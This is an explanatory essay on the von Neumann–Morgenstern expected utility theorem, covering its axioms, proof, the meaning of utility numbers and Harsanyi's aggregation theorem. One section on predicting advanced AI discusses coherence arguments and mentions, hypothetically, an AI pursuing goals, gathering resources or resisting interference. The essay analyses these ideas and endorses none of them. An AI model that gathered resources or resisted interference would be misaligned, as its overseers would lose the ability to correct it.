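# Von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility: does it distinguish probability from magnitude of value?

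## Lotteries, preferences and what the theorem proves

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It applies to any agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) whose preferences among gambles obey four conditions, called axioms. For every such agent, each possible outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers whichever of any two gambles has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities, found by multiplying each utility by the outcome's probability and adding the products. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof to the second edition in 1947.

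The advice to maximise an average of this kind is two centuries older. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, yet a pauper would be unwise to pay 9,000 for it, while a rich man might sensibly do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this example and Bernoulli's explanation that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Bernoulli started from what money is worth to a person and recommended maximising the expectation of that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from preferences among gambles and derived the utilities from them.

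Expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds the products, and a product alone does not show whether the probability or the utility was large. If the status quo has utility 0, a 1% chance of an outcome with utility 1,000 adds as much as a sure outcome with utility 10. How the theorem's proof constructs the utility numbers determines whether this is a sensible way to treat long shots, and whether the figure of 1,000 measures anything about how good the outcome is.

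### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything that matters to the agent. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. "Life on a boat, no storm damage" is too thin a description if the person also cares about money, because it covers both a comfortable year and a destitute one. Thoma cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is incomplete if the agent would like the outcome better with some further circumstance than without it.

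A lottery is a list of outcomes, each with a known probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a 20% chance of a car, a 50% chance of some cash and a 30% chance of a holiday together make a lottery. A guaranteed holiday is also a lottery, because it gives one outcome a probability of 1.

The mixture pL + (1 − p)M gives the agent lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) works through an example with three prizes, where L gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and M gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A mixture of 60% L and 40% M gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The theory treats this mixture as a single lottery, defined only by its prizes and their probabilities. In the same way, a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of an even gamble between a million dollars and death is the lottery with 40% banana, 30% million dollars and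 30% death.

The agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M if it finds L at least as good as M. It strictly prefers L to M if it weakly prefers L to M but not M to L, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. These preferences also rank outcomes, since preferring Paris to Rome means preferring a lottery that gives Paris for certain to one that gives Rome for certain.

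### The four axioms

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M, or M to L, or both. Example: offered a week in Paris or a week in Rome, it prefers one or is indifferent, and never finds the two impossible to compare.
2. Transitivity. If the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N. Example: an agent that prefers a car to a boat and a boat to a bicycle prefers the car to the bicycle.
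3. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and the mixture pA + (1 − p)C. Example: if it likes Paris better than Rome and Rome better than a remote village, some chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, is exactly as good as Rome.
4. Independence. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any p above 0, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when it weakly prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N. Example: an agent that prefers a red apple to a green one also prefers a 60% chance of the red apple to a 60% chance of the green one, if in both cases it gets an orange otherwise.

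People often find options hard to compare, so the completeness axiom doesn't describe them accurately. Li defends it as a simplification, but it is a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the life of an ascetic monk and the life of a happy libertine. There may be no right answer about which life contains more good, but an agent that obeys the axiom still has to rank them.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers the car to the boat, the boat to the bicycle and the bicycle to the car will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it has its first possession back and less money. Thoma raises a difficulty that affects all the axioms. Suppose someone counts "the car, when the alternative was a boat" and "the car, when the alternative was a bicycle" as two different outcomes. Then the preferences no longer form a cycle, and the agent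 has not violated transitivity. The axioms constrain very little unless there is some limit on how finely outcomes may be divided, but it is hard to forbid such descriptions outright, because outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. The philosopher John Broome proposes that rationality also requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways it would be irrational to care about.

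The continuity axiom excludes outcomes that are infinitely worse, or infinitely better, than others. Suppose an agent prefers $100 to $40, and $40 to death. The axiom requires the agent to accept some nonzero chance of death, perhaps an extremely small one, to get $100 instead of $40. An agent that refuses every such chance has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because no real number is low enough to represent the utility of death.

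The argument for independence is that the shared part of the two mixtures cannot matter. If the agent ends up with N, it would have had N whichever mixture it chose. If not, it faces L or M, and it already prefers one of them. But the shared part can be hard to see in a finished list of probabilities. Li's numerical example has three prizes, with L = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and M = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Mixing 60% of each with 40% of N = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives (0.46, 0.22, 0.32) and (0.34, 0.16, 0.50). Independence requires an agent that prefers L to M to prefer the first of these lists to the second, although the lists themselves don't show that 40% of each came from N. Critics attack independence more often than any other axiom, and people's choices in some well-known experiments violate it.

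### How the proof builds a utility function

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved can now be put exactly. If an agent's preferences obey the four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

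With finitely many outcomes, the proof shows how to find u by asking the agent questions. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank the outcomes, so some outcome b is at least as good as all the others, and some outcome w is at least as bad. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent among all lotteries, and we can assign every outcome utility 0. Otherwise, we measure utility using lotteries that give b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p. We call such a lottery the p-gamble.

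The agent prefers p-gambles with a higher p, and the proof relies on independence. Suppose the two gambles are at 70% and 30%. The agent prefers b to w, so by independence it prefers a 70% chance of b and a 30% chance of w to a 70% chance of w and a 30% chance of w. The first mixture is the 70% gamble and the second is just w, so the agent prefers the 70% gamble to w. The 30% gamble gives the same probabilities as a 3/7 chance of the 70% gamble and a 4/7 chance of w. Replacing that w with the 70% gamble turns the whole into the 70% gamble, and by independence the agent prefers this to the 30% gamble. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

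Let the p-gamble give the best outcome b with probability p and the worst outcome w otherwise. By continuity, for each outcome x there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and the p-gamble. There is only one such p, because the agent strictly prefers the gamble to x at any higher p and strictly prefers x to the gamble at any lower p. Let u(x) be that probability. Then u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

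Suppose, for example, that the possible outcomes are $100, $40 and nothing. If the agent finds a 60% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, exactly as good as $40 for certain, then u($40) = 0.6 on a scale where u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. The gamble pays $60 on average, so this agent is willing to give up $20 of expected money for certainty.

We can also use independence to show that these numbers predict the agent's choices among all the other lotteries. In any lottery L, the agent is indifferent between the first prize, x₁, and the u(x₁)-gamble, so by independence it is indifferent to replacing x₁ with that gamble inside L. The same is true of every other prize. Replacing them all, one at a time, produces a lottery that pays only b or w, and by transitivity the agent is indifferent between this lottery and L. The chance of b in the new lottery is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected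 utility of L. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good to the agent as the p-gamble whose p equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers p-gambles with a higher p, it prefers lotteries with a higher expected utility.

In the example, the agent is indifferent between $40 for certain and a 60% chance of $100. Replacing the $40 with that gamble turns an even chance of $40 or nothing into a 30% chance of $100. The agent must therefore prefer a 35% chance of $100 to the even chance of $40, and the even chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $100. Choosing otherwise would violate at least one axiom. The theorem's content is that this one indifference, together with the axioms, settles the agent's preference between any two lotteries over the three prizes.

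Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by the expectation of some function u obeys all four axioms. Independence holds because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p·EU(L) + (1 − p)·EU(N). When the agent compares this lottery with pM + (1 − p)N, the term (1 − p)·EU(N) appears on both sides and cancels.

Proof-checking software has verified the theorem more than once. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) proves both directions in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Li's 2025 proof, written in Lean 4, another such program, covers existence and uniqueness for finitely many outcomes. Li divides the independence axiom into one rule for strict preference and another for indifference. Li's continuity axiom requires that some mixture of A and C be strictly better than B and some other mixture strictly worse, rather than that some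 mixture be exactly as good as B.

As printed, that version of continuity is too strong. It applies even when B is the same lottery as A, and then it requires some mixture of A with a worse lottery to be better than A, which contradicts independence. Only an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries satisfies Li's axioms as they stand. Requiring A to be strictly better than B, and B strictly better than C, fixes the problem, and Parsert and Kaliszyk avoid it by using the exact match. A machine check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person still has to check the assumptions.

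### What the utility numbers mean

By this construction, a utility is a probability. The statement u($40) = 0.6 means that the agent would exchange $40 for a 60% chance of $100, but not for a smaller chance. The procedure does not measure how much the agent would enjoy $40 or benefit from it.

The choice of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst was a convenience, and other scales serve equally well. How much freedom is there? Suppose that v is another function whose expectation gives the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between x and the u(x)-gamble, so v must give the two the same expected value:

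v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]·u(x) + v(w).

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This is called a positive affine transformation, and the utilities are unique up to such a transformation. Multiplying the example by 200 and subtracting 50 turns 0, 0.6 and 1 into −50, 70 and 150, and an agent with these utilities makes the same choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Utilities can't show that one outcome is twice as good as another, because their ratio depends on where the zero is placed. We also can't compare Alice's 10 with Bob's 10, because each of them has a separate zero and unit.

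Ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes. On the first scale, utility rises by 0.6 from nothing to $40 and by 0.4 from $40 to $100, a ratio of 1.5. On the other scale the steps are 120 and 80, and the ratio is again 1.5. This ratio is the rate at which the agent will trade one change in probability for another. If the agent's lottery gives some probability to each of the three prizes, moving 2 percentage points from $40 to nothing lowers expected utility by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and moving 3 points from $40 to $100 raises it by 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012. The agent is therefore willing to accept both changes together, and will require at least 1.5 points moved from $40 to $100 for each point moved from $40 to nothing.

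Utilities therefore carry more information than an order of preference, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but is encumbered whatever the weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains and is dry and free if it does not. If the utilities are 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and 10 for free, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 2, 4 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. Reading the utilities as probabilities explains the change. The first walker finds being encumbered as good as a 50% chance of being free and a 50% chance of getting wet. The second finds it as good as a one-in-three chance of being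 free, and otherwise getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40% chance of being free, which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given. They are part of the description of each lottery, as they would be at a fair roulette wheel, and the agent accepts them; its preferences play no part in fixing them. Some writers reserve the word "risk" for this situation. Thoma distinguishes it from "uncertainty", in which the agent has to judge the probabilities itself, "ambiguity", in which it can do so for only some states of the world, and "ignorance", in which it cannot do so at all. Most decisions outside casinos fall under one of the last three. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well, though it requires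 stronger assumptions.

The agent must also be indifferent to where the randomness comes from. A single spin of a wheel with a 30% chance of $100 is the same lottery as a coin toss that, on heads, leads to a spin with a 60% chance of $100, because both give the same prizes with the same probabilities. The proof relies on this whenever it replaces a prize with a gamble and combines the probabilities. Some people, however, enjoy the suspense of a second draw, and others distrust gambles that come in stages. Treating "$100 after two draws" and "$100 after one" as different outcomes could account for these preferences, but a lottery with one draw cannot have "$100 after two draws" as its prize, so some of the mixtures that the axioms refer to would no longer make sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that their framework could not consistently include a separate utility of gambling.

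The construction above also assumes a best and a worst outcome. With infinitely many outcomes there may be neither, and utilities may then grow without limit, which matters a lot for gambles with a small chance of a very large payoff.

The theorem shows that an agent obeying the axioms chooses as if it were maximising an expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg object that being describable in this way is different from having such utilities. The same preferences also fit other descriptions, including some on which the agent does not maximise expected utility, so the theorem alone cannot show that the expected-utility description is the right one.

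The agent that is indifferent between $40 and a 60% chance of $100 may regard $40 as six-tenths of the way, in real worth, from nothing to $100, or it may regard $40 as only four-tenths of the way and dislike taking risks. Do its utilities measure how good the outcomes are, or only which exchanges it will accept? If a large enough utility can make up for any small probability, must a one-in-a-billion chance of something enormous count for as much as a small gain for certain? When nobody supplies the probabilities, can we tell from an agent's choices which part of a decision came from its beliefs and which from its values?

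## The view that utility only records choices among lotteries

Many economists have held that VNM utilities, the numbers the theorem assigns to outcomes, describe only which lotteries an agent prefers. On this view, the utility of 0.6 for $40 records an exchange the agent will accept, and we cannot infer from it how much good the $40 would do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remarks support this reading. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They did not start with a known quantity, such as satisfaction, and discover that agents ought to average it.

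This definition of utility answered a doubt that economists had raised early in the twentieth century. As Wolfgang Schwarz describes in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices are the only secure evidence about utility. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk has ranked the drinks, but utilities of 100, 0 and −8 fit those choices as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. If utilities recorded only the ranking, the advice to maximise expected utility would be useless, because numbers that keep the same ranking can favour different choices, as in the umbrella example. Schwarz explains that von Neumann's method uses the expected-utility rule in reverse, to derive utilities from preferences among lotteries.

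The result is more than a ranking of outcomes, but it does not bring back the older idea of utility as an amount of satisfaction. Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) that the older economists and von Neumann and Morgenstern had used one word for two things, measured by different procedures whose results need not agree. William Baumol went further in *The Cardinal Which Is Ordinal* (1958), promising to show that the new index is "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense (quoted by the economics site Econlib). The index ranks lotteries, and the averaging is a convenient way to calculate the ranking.

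### Preferences come before utilities

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed mistakes that newcomers make about utility. The first is to think that someone prefers one lottery to another because the first has a higher expected utility. We assign the higher utility because the person prefers that lottery, so the utility can't explain the preference.

Luce and Raiffa accepted that utilities can still guide decisions. A person who has clear preferences between simple lotteries and accepts the axioms can use the utilities to work out what to choose in a complicated case. But the guidance comes from the simple preferences and the axioms. We need not suppose that the person also has an inner quantity, called utility, that explains those preferences.

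This affects a common argument for maximising expected utility, which Schwarz sets out. Its premises are that a rational agent's preferences obey the axioms, that preferences obeying the axioms can be represented by a utility function, and that this function is the agent's true utility function. It concludes that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. If "utility" means only the numbers that the theorem produces, the third premise is true by definition, and the conclusion adds nothing to the advice to obey the axioms. If "utility" means how strongly the agent wants things, the third premise needs a separate argument, which the theorem does not provide.

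### Two people with the same utility function

Suppose Maya and Tom each have to choose among lotteries over how much longer they will live: 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, where 0 means immediate death. Both are indifferent between 10 years for certain and a 50% chance of 40 years, with death otherwise. They are also indifferent between 20 years for certain and a 75% chance of 40, and between 30 years for certain and a 90% chance of 40. The table gives these probabilities, which are their utilities, and how good each of them thinks each lifespan is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

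| Further years | Utility (both) | How good, for Maya | How good, for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 75 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 90 | 75 |
| 40 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Maya thinks that each added decade is worth less than the one before. She doesn't dislike risk, and she judges a gamble by the average value of its outcomes. A 50% chance of 40 years is worth 50 points to her, the same as 10 years for certain.

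Tom thinks every decade is worth 25 points. The 50% chance of 40 years is worth 50 points to him on average, twice as much as the 10 certain years, but he dislikes leaving his life to chance, so he is indifferent between the two options.

The theorem uses only Maya's and Tom's preferences among lotteries, so it gives them the same utility function. They will also agree about every other lottery over these lifespans. For example, both are indifferent between 20 years for certain and an even chance of 10 or 40 years. The gamble gives 25 years on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, the same as the utility of 20 years.

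With death at 0, 40 years has twice the utility of 10 years for both Maya and Tom. Maya thinks 40 years is twice as good as 10, but Tom thinks it is four times as good. "Twice the utility" therefore means only that either of them would exchange any chance of 10 years for half that chance of 40, if death is the other possible outcome in both cases.

Tom's dislike of gambling has to take a particular form for this to work. Suppose he instead deducted a fixed 10 points from any option that involved chance. Twenty years for certain would be worth 50 points, and an even chance of 20 or 21 years would be worth 51.25 − 10 = 41.25. He would choose the certain 20 years, even though the gamble could not turn out worse and might turn out better. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should not reject a lottery that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of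 outcome and a better chance of reaching some. Wakker, Diecidue and Schmidt, in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (2004), showed that almost any liking or dislike of gambling for its own sake violates either this principle or transitivity.

So Tom's caution must come from how he weighs the outcomes. When he compares gambles, he gives more weight to a decade added to a short life than to one added to a long life, though he thinks the two decades are equally good. Someone who believes that only choices give utility any meaning will say that the last two columns of the table describe no real difference between Tom and Maya. Someone with a more moderate version of the view can accept that they differ, and that they could explain the difference if we asked, but deny that VNM utility captures it.

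Luce and Raiffa, who took the moderate position, argued that it is a fallacy to infer from u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D) that the change from B to A is more desirable than the change from D to C. They imagined a person with a strong aversion to gambling, who is indifferent between paying $9 and an even chance of paying $10 or nothing. The utilities of paying nothing, $9 and $10 are then 1, ½ and 0. Going from paying $10 to paying $9 raises utility as much as going from paying $9 to paying nothing, but few people would call the two changes equally enjoyable. Luce and Raiffa thought someone might construct a theory that compares such changes, but in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the agent compares only lotteries.

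Another of their fallacies is that an agent choosing between two lotteries with the same expected utility should prefer the one whose utilities are less spread out, because it is safer. Maya and Tom are indifferent between 20 certain years and the even chance of 10 or 40. Advising Tom to take the 20 years for safety would count his caution twice, because the utilities already include it.

### Welfare, sacrifice and adding up

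In *VNM expected utility theory*, the mathematician Andrew Critch lists things that VNM utility is not designed to do, and credits the list to Wikipedia. It is not designed to predict the behavior of people who break the axioms, or to measure well-being. It applies to whole outcomes, so a car has no utility apart from the life in which someone owns it. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so VNM utility is not designed to be added up across people. An agent also cannot sacrifice its own VNM utility for someone else.

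If a woman gives up her holiday to nurse a friend because, all things considered, she prefers to, then nursing the friend has the higher utility for her by definition. She has therefore not sacrificed utility, though she may have sacrificed her comfort. Critch suggests the word "welfare" for what she gave up, and expects a person's welfare and VNM utility to be correlated, but not closely enough for either to be an accurate guide to the other.

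Critch imagines a group that chooses a charity by adding up its members' utilities. Each member reports a utility for every option, and the group picks the option with the highest total. To stop anyone from dominating by reporting giant numbers, the group requires everyone's utilities to have the same average and the same spread over time. This gives the members comparable power over decisions, not comparable welfare. The distinction matters for the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities, to which Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected on similar grounds.

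### Choosing "as if"

An agent that chooses as if it were maximising expected utility need not contain a utility function or calculate anything. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage made this point about economics in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), using the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by assuming they follow the mathematical formulas for the ball's best path, even if the player has never seen the formulas.

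Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a more detailed example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people. By doing the opposite, he would save two more people and spend $900,000 less. If no such change would help, his decisions fit some consistent price for a life, at least for options that are small relative to his budget.

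The price per life is our summary of Robert's choices, and he doesn't need to have one in mind. He may find the idea of such a price repellent, and just adjust his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. Then a price of $510,000 fits his behaviour just as well as $590,000.

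VNM utilities describe how an agent ranks lotteries, given what it now believes. The agent's choices are evidence of that ranking, so it is slightly too strong to call the utilities a record of choices. The theorem requires preferences between all pairs of lotteries, and a real agent faces very few of them. Schwarz points out that we can't fill the gaps just by asking what the agent would choose if we offered it the other pairs, because the offer would change what it believes. For example, if someone who wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano were offered a lottery that gives one or the other, the offer would be astonishing news about what is possible. Actual choices can mislead too. A person who takes an apple instead of a banana may believe that the banana is made of wax, or may like both equally and have picked at random.

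### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The as-if reading threatens to make the theorem empty, because it lets us describe an agent that follows any policy as maximising expected utility. Let a policy be a rule that fixes the agent's next action after every possible history, and let outcomes be whole histories of the world, including everything the agent does. Assign utility 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions are the ones the policy requires, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is then certain to get utility 1, which is the maximum. If the policy includes coin tosses, we can give utility 1 to every history that it could produce.

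The theorem rules out any behaviour only if we limit what counts as an outcome, as Thoma's point about the car, the boat and the bicycle suggested. A note to *A model for the experimental measurement of the utility of gambling* (Royden, Suppes and Walsh, 1959) gives an example of behaviour that would refute the theory. Someone who plays Russian roulette, and prefers a high probability of a bad outcome to a low one, has no VNM utility function over those outcomes. Luce and Raiffa considered a mountain climber who prefers life to death but also prefers a risky climb to staying safely at home. They proposed a richer list of outcomes, in which surviving a dangerous climb, with its thrill, differs from merely being alive, rather than concluding that the climber is irrational. We could treat the roulette player in the same way, and the player's behaviour would then no longer refute the theory.

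Sometimes the finer description is reasonable. *Why you must maximize expected utility* describes Alice, a manager who has decided to give an employee, Bob, the same bonus as last year. She then learns of a project that Bob would love. She can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him for it and gives him a larger bonus to compensate. An option she didn't take, recommending Bob, has changed her ranking of the two bonuses. Her preferences are inconsistent if the outcomes are just the two sizes of bonus, but consistent if "a larger bonus for someone whom I held back" is a separate outcome.

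### Predicting advanced AI systems

Yudkowsky argues that we should expect a very capable AI to look to us at least roughly like an expected-utility maximiser, because we won't catch it wasting what it wants. He supports this prediction with arguments about consistency. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a trader starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No consistent rate of exchange between apples and oranges fits her trades. Yudkowsky argues more generally, including for gambles, that if we can't view an agent as maximising expected utility, it is giving up something it wants for nothing.

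Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but an advanced AI's remaining mistakes might be too subtle for people to notice, so it would still look consistent to us. He also describes the examples as informal arguments that a theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs. For uncertain choices, he cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

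Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, if utilities are assigned to whole histories. The trader has wasted 3 apples only if she wants apples. If she wants to make exactly those trades, she has lost nothing. So "this AI will maximise expected utility" doesn't imply that it will pursue goals in the world, gather resources or resist interference. Predicting any of these requires a further assumption about what the AI's utilities are about.

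*Why you must maximize expected utility* proposes a limit on what counts as an outcome, which might supply the missing content. Outcomes should leave out everything that doesn't matter to the agent, and they must be features of the world, not facts about which agent is choosing. For example, two AIs could have the same preferences and beliefs, with one controlling the stock markets and the other the nuclear arsenals. If each cares about whether it could itself have blown up the Earth, they have a conflict of interest despite their shared preferences. Under this rule, Alice may want Bob to have a larger bonus whenever the company has held him back, but she must want this no matter who is making the decision.

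This is a real restriction, but it doesn't exclude the twitching robot. An agent could care whether the robot twitches at noon, since that is a feature of the world. The restriction rules out particular behaviour only if we know what the agent doesn't care about, and we can't learn that from its choices if every choice is compatible with some set of concerns.

A better answer to Shah is that some utility functions are useful for prediction and others are not. We have to know everything the robot will do before we can write down the function that rewards it for doing so. But after watching Robert accept and reject a few dozen options, we can estimate his price for a life and predict his next decision, and that prediction could turn out wrong. If an AI's developers train it to make money or finish software projects, that is some evidence that its utilities concern money or finished projects.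 Yudkowsky's argument then has force, because an AI that wants money and pays to go round in a circle is losing what it wants. But the evidence about its goals comes from its training, and the consistency argument can't replace that evidence.

Elliott Thornley raised a separate difficulty in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent that finds some pairs of options impossible to compare violates the completeness axiom, but no series of swaps can leave it worse off if it never takes an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. *Why you must maximize expected utility* objects to this kind of dependence on the past because, if the aim is to save lives, it is hard to see why the better plan at 12:01 should depend on which plans were available at 11:59. This objection is persuasive if one plan is better, but Thornley's agent regards the plans as neither better, worse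 nor equal, and the objection gives it no reason to start comparing them.

Experimenters can avoid the problem of fine descriptions by fixing the outcomes in advance. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a short text, and fitted utilities to the answers. In larger models, preferences were more consistent and the utilities of lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. The models could have failed this test because the same text always counted as the same outcome. However, the choices were answers to written questions, and a model that ranks descriptions consistently may not act on that ranking during a long task.

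## The view that utility measures how good outcomes are

Many philosophers and some economists hold that VNM utilities measure how good outcomes are. The central claim of this view is that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected goodness is higher. John Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have assumed it in 1738. If the hypothesis is true, the uniqueness part of the theorem implies that utility and goodness agree up to a positive affine transformation.

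If utility measures how good outcomes are, then on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, an outcome with utility 0.6 is six-tenths of the way from worst to best in goodness. But people sometimes prefer what is bad for them, so defenders of this view often apply the axioms to a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for a person, rather than by the person's preferences. The theorem holds for any ranking that obeys the axioms, and Broome argues in *The Coherence of Good* (1991) that rankings by goodness do.

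The hypothesis isn't obviously true. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, imagines that the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours someone spends thinking about philosophy. Under the hypothesis, one hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome thinks the certain hour could quite plausibly be better. Bernoulli showed that a sensible person can be cautious about money, and it seems possible to be cautious about goodness too.

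### What an amount of goodness could mean

John Harsanyi, the view's best-known defender, gave a weak argument for it in 1975. He wrote that a VNM utility function is, "as its name shows", a utility function, so its main purpose is to indicate how important various goals are to a person. Broome replies that Harsanyi has mistaken a technical term for ordinary English. Kenneth Arrow had already explained the difficulty with the view in 1951. We could replace a person's utilities with their squares and describe the person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers, and the person's choices would be the same. The VNM scale gives the simplest statement of the rule, but this doesn't make it a measure of welfare.

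A better argument is that it's unclear what the rival scale is supposed to measure. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, compares well-being with the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People could often say which of two lives was better, but it wasn't settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another.

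On this view, comparisons between risky options determine how much better one outcome is than another. Outcome B is halfway in goodness between C and A if getting B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar comparison with temperature, which people could only rank as hotter or colder until thermometers gave equal differences a meaning. If this is what we mean by amounts of goodness, nobody can be cautious about goodness itself, because the measurement already includes any caution about outcomes.

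Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale. If happiness comes in smallest steps, we could count the steps between two states. If it depends on how fast certain neurons fire, we could use the firing rate. But a change of many small steps might matter very little, and there is no reason to expect a firing rate to track importance either. A scale based on how good lotteries are has an advantage because it reflects how large a chance of one improvement is worth giving up for a chance of another.

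### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that connects risk with the weighing of one person's good against another's. In Greaves's version, it makes three assumptions about lotteries that affect a fixed group of people:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms.
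3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto principle, named after the economist.

Under the theorem's assumptions, overall utility, which economists call social utility, is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. With two people, and ignoring any added constant, W = a·u₁ + b·u₂, where a and b are positive.

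Suppose a charity can pay for an operation for Ann, an operation for Ben, or a drug that helps both a little. For each of them, no treatment has utility 0 and the operation has utility 1. The drug is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of her operation, and as good for Ben as a 30% chance of his, so its utilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose Ann's operation is as good overall as a 50% chance of Ben's. We can then set overall utility at 0 for no treatment, 1 for Ann's operation and 2 for Ben's.

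We can work out how good the drug is overall by comparing it with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of Ann's operation, a 30% chance of Ben's and a 10% chance of nothing. The lottery is exactly as good as the drug for Ann, and also for Ben, so by the Pareto principle it is as good overall. The drug's overall utility is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, which is Ann's utility plus twice Ben's.

The general proof uses the same idea. Two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility must be equally good overall, so overall expected utility depends only on the individual expected utilities. Because overall and individual utilities are all averaged by probability, overall utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

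The theorem does not supply the weights. With weights of 1 and 2, the drug is better than Ann's operation, but with equal weights the drug's total would be 0.9 and Ann's operation would be better. We could run Ben's scale from 0 to 2 and call the result an unweighted sum, but this would not show that the operation does Ben twice as much good. Utilitarianism holds that overall goodness is the sum of people's well-being, and Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of it.

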